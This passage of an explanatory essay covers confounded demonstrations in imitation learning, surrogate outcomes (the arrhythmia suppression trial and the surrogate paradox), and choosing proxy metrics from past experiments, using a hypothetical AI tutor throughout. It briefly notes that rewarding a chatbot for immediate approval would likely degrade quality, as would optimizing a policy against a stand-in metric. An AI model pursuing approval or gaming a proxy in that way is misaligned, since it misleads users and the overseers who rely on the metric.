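The researchers tested the method on 12 Atari games. An expert program played with the full screen visible, and the learner received records of the expert's moves with part of the screen hidden. In Pong, the expert tends to hit the ball towards the centre when its opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent gets records in which central shots work unusually well.

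On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 across the games. Ordinary deep Q-learning averaged 0.10 on the same kind of data. In Pong, the new method won by 21 points on average, while ordinary deep Q-learning lost by about 21.

Confounding may explain only part of this large difference. Another ordinary learner practised by itself on the partly hidden screen, so it had no confounded demonstrations, yet it averaged just 0.13 after the same million steps. The hidden parts, such as the score, were ones a player could do without. Li and colleagues note that this learner improves gradually, usually starting after about three million steps. Their method also favours actions that the expert often takes, so some of its success may come from staying close to good play.

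They suggest extending the approach to human feedback on language models, where mood, culture and social norms influence ratings. But almost any particular response has a probability near zero in the logs, so its lower bound would be close to the worst possible outcome. A designer could get tighter bounds by grouping responses, for example by whether they contain a recap, but would then have to choose which features matter.

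### Stand-in outcomes and the arrhythmia trial

The company might reward its tutor for results on a mid-term test instead of the final exam. Medical researchers call an early measure like this a surrogate outcome. A surrogate is useful if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters, which requires much more than a correlation between the two outcomes.

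The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case where a surrogate failed. People who have premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress those beats. The trial recruited 2,309 patients and first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed their premature beats. It then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose beats had been suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo.

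According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients (7.7%) on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died within an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. A Journal Watch summary of the final results (1991) gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The case report *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that a later trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

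Without a placebo group, the drugs might have looked effective. Patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a lower risk of dying from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor comparing the two groups could have credited the drugs with a difference that reflected the patients' underlying health.

The drugs did more harm than the AI tutor's recaps, which were merely useless when they didn't displace practice. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out:

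1. With or without the treatment, people with a better surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
2. For every level of the surrogate, the treatment makes people at least as likely to exceed it.
3. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

If the first two conditions held in the arrhythmia trial, the third must have failed, meaning that the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of premature beats didn't capture. Data on premature beats alone could not have revealed this effect.

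*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, or when the surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated. For example, suppose a tutor affects exam marks only through homework. An extra hour of homework raises the mark by 1 for two thirds of pupils and lowers it by 1 for the other third, who are already exhausted, so the average effect is positive. A new tutor persuades the first group to do another half-hour and the exhausted group another three hours. Average homework rises by 1⅓ hours, but the average mark falls by two thirds of a mark.

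Trial results can also mislead when people apply them too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's warning, without relevant data, to people with other heart conditions. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and relatively few had received procedures to restore blood flow.

### Learning stand-ins from past experiments

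Online platforms face the same problem thousands of times a year. They want users to stay for months or years, but most of their experiments last a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

The participants thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It was often hard to improve on a simple early version of the long-term measure. For the tutor company, that would mean using a mid-term exam rather than an elaborate score based on clicks and transcripts.

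Short-term effects more often reverse when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Removing the controls on clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effects. Rewarding a chatbot for immediate approval would likely have a similar effect, although this experiment involved a social feed.

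A platform can fit a stand-in for long-run outcomes to ordinary user records, but free time can bias it, because people with more free time tend to be more active both this week and next year. The participants therefore preferred to learn stand-ins from experiments. A statistician collects past experiments that measured both short-run and long-run effects, and looks for short-run effects that predict the long-run ones. Random assignment keeps users' free time from biasing the estimate of each effect.

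Chance can still create a false relationship. If a treatment group happens to contain unusually keen users, its measured short-run and long-run effects will both be too high. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then use the short-run effect in one half to predict the long-run effect in the other. The two halves share the same true effects but have independent errors.

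Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, instead estimate the noise in each experiment and adjust for it. They define a stand-in's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect, which equals

correlation between the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the stand-in's true effects).

The best stand-in for the long-term effect depends on the size of the experiment, because noise matters less with more users. Suppose one candidate has a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-term effect, but its noise variance is three times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.4. A second candidate has a true correlation of only 0.5, but its noise variance is 0.2 times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.46 and it is the better choice. With ten times as many users, the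 noise variances shrink to a tenth, the qualities become 0.70 and 0.50, and the first candidate is better.

In a test on 307 past experiments with a recommendation system, a weighted combination of three measures had a quality of 0.302 on held-out experiments. An earlier method of combining the measures scored 0.279, and the best single measure scored 0.258. These gains are modest, and the method assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones.

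A platform also needs at least as many long experiments as its stand-in has components, and most organizations have few. Those they have aren't a random sample, because teams usually stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad.

Optimizing a policy against a stand-in can make new experiments unlike the old ones. One workshop participant described finding that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, and then raising 7-day engagement by sending users a notification every 7 days. Past experiments had raised 7-day engagement in other ways, so the relationship they showed with 60-day engagement may no longer hold. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. If the tutor company learns a mid-term measure from trials of small changes, it can reasonably use that measure to judge another small change of the same kind. But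 if it trains a policy against the measure, it would need the final exam results of the new policy's pupils to find out whether the measure still predicts them.
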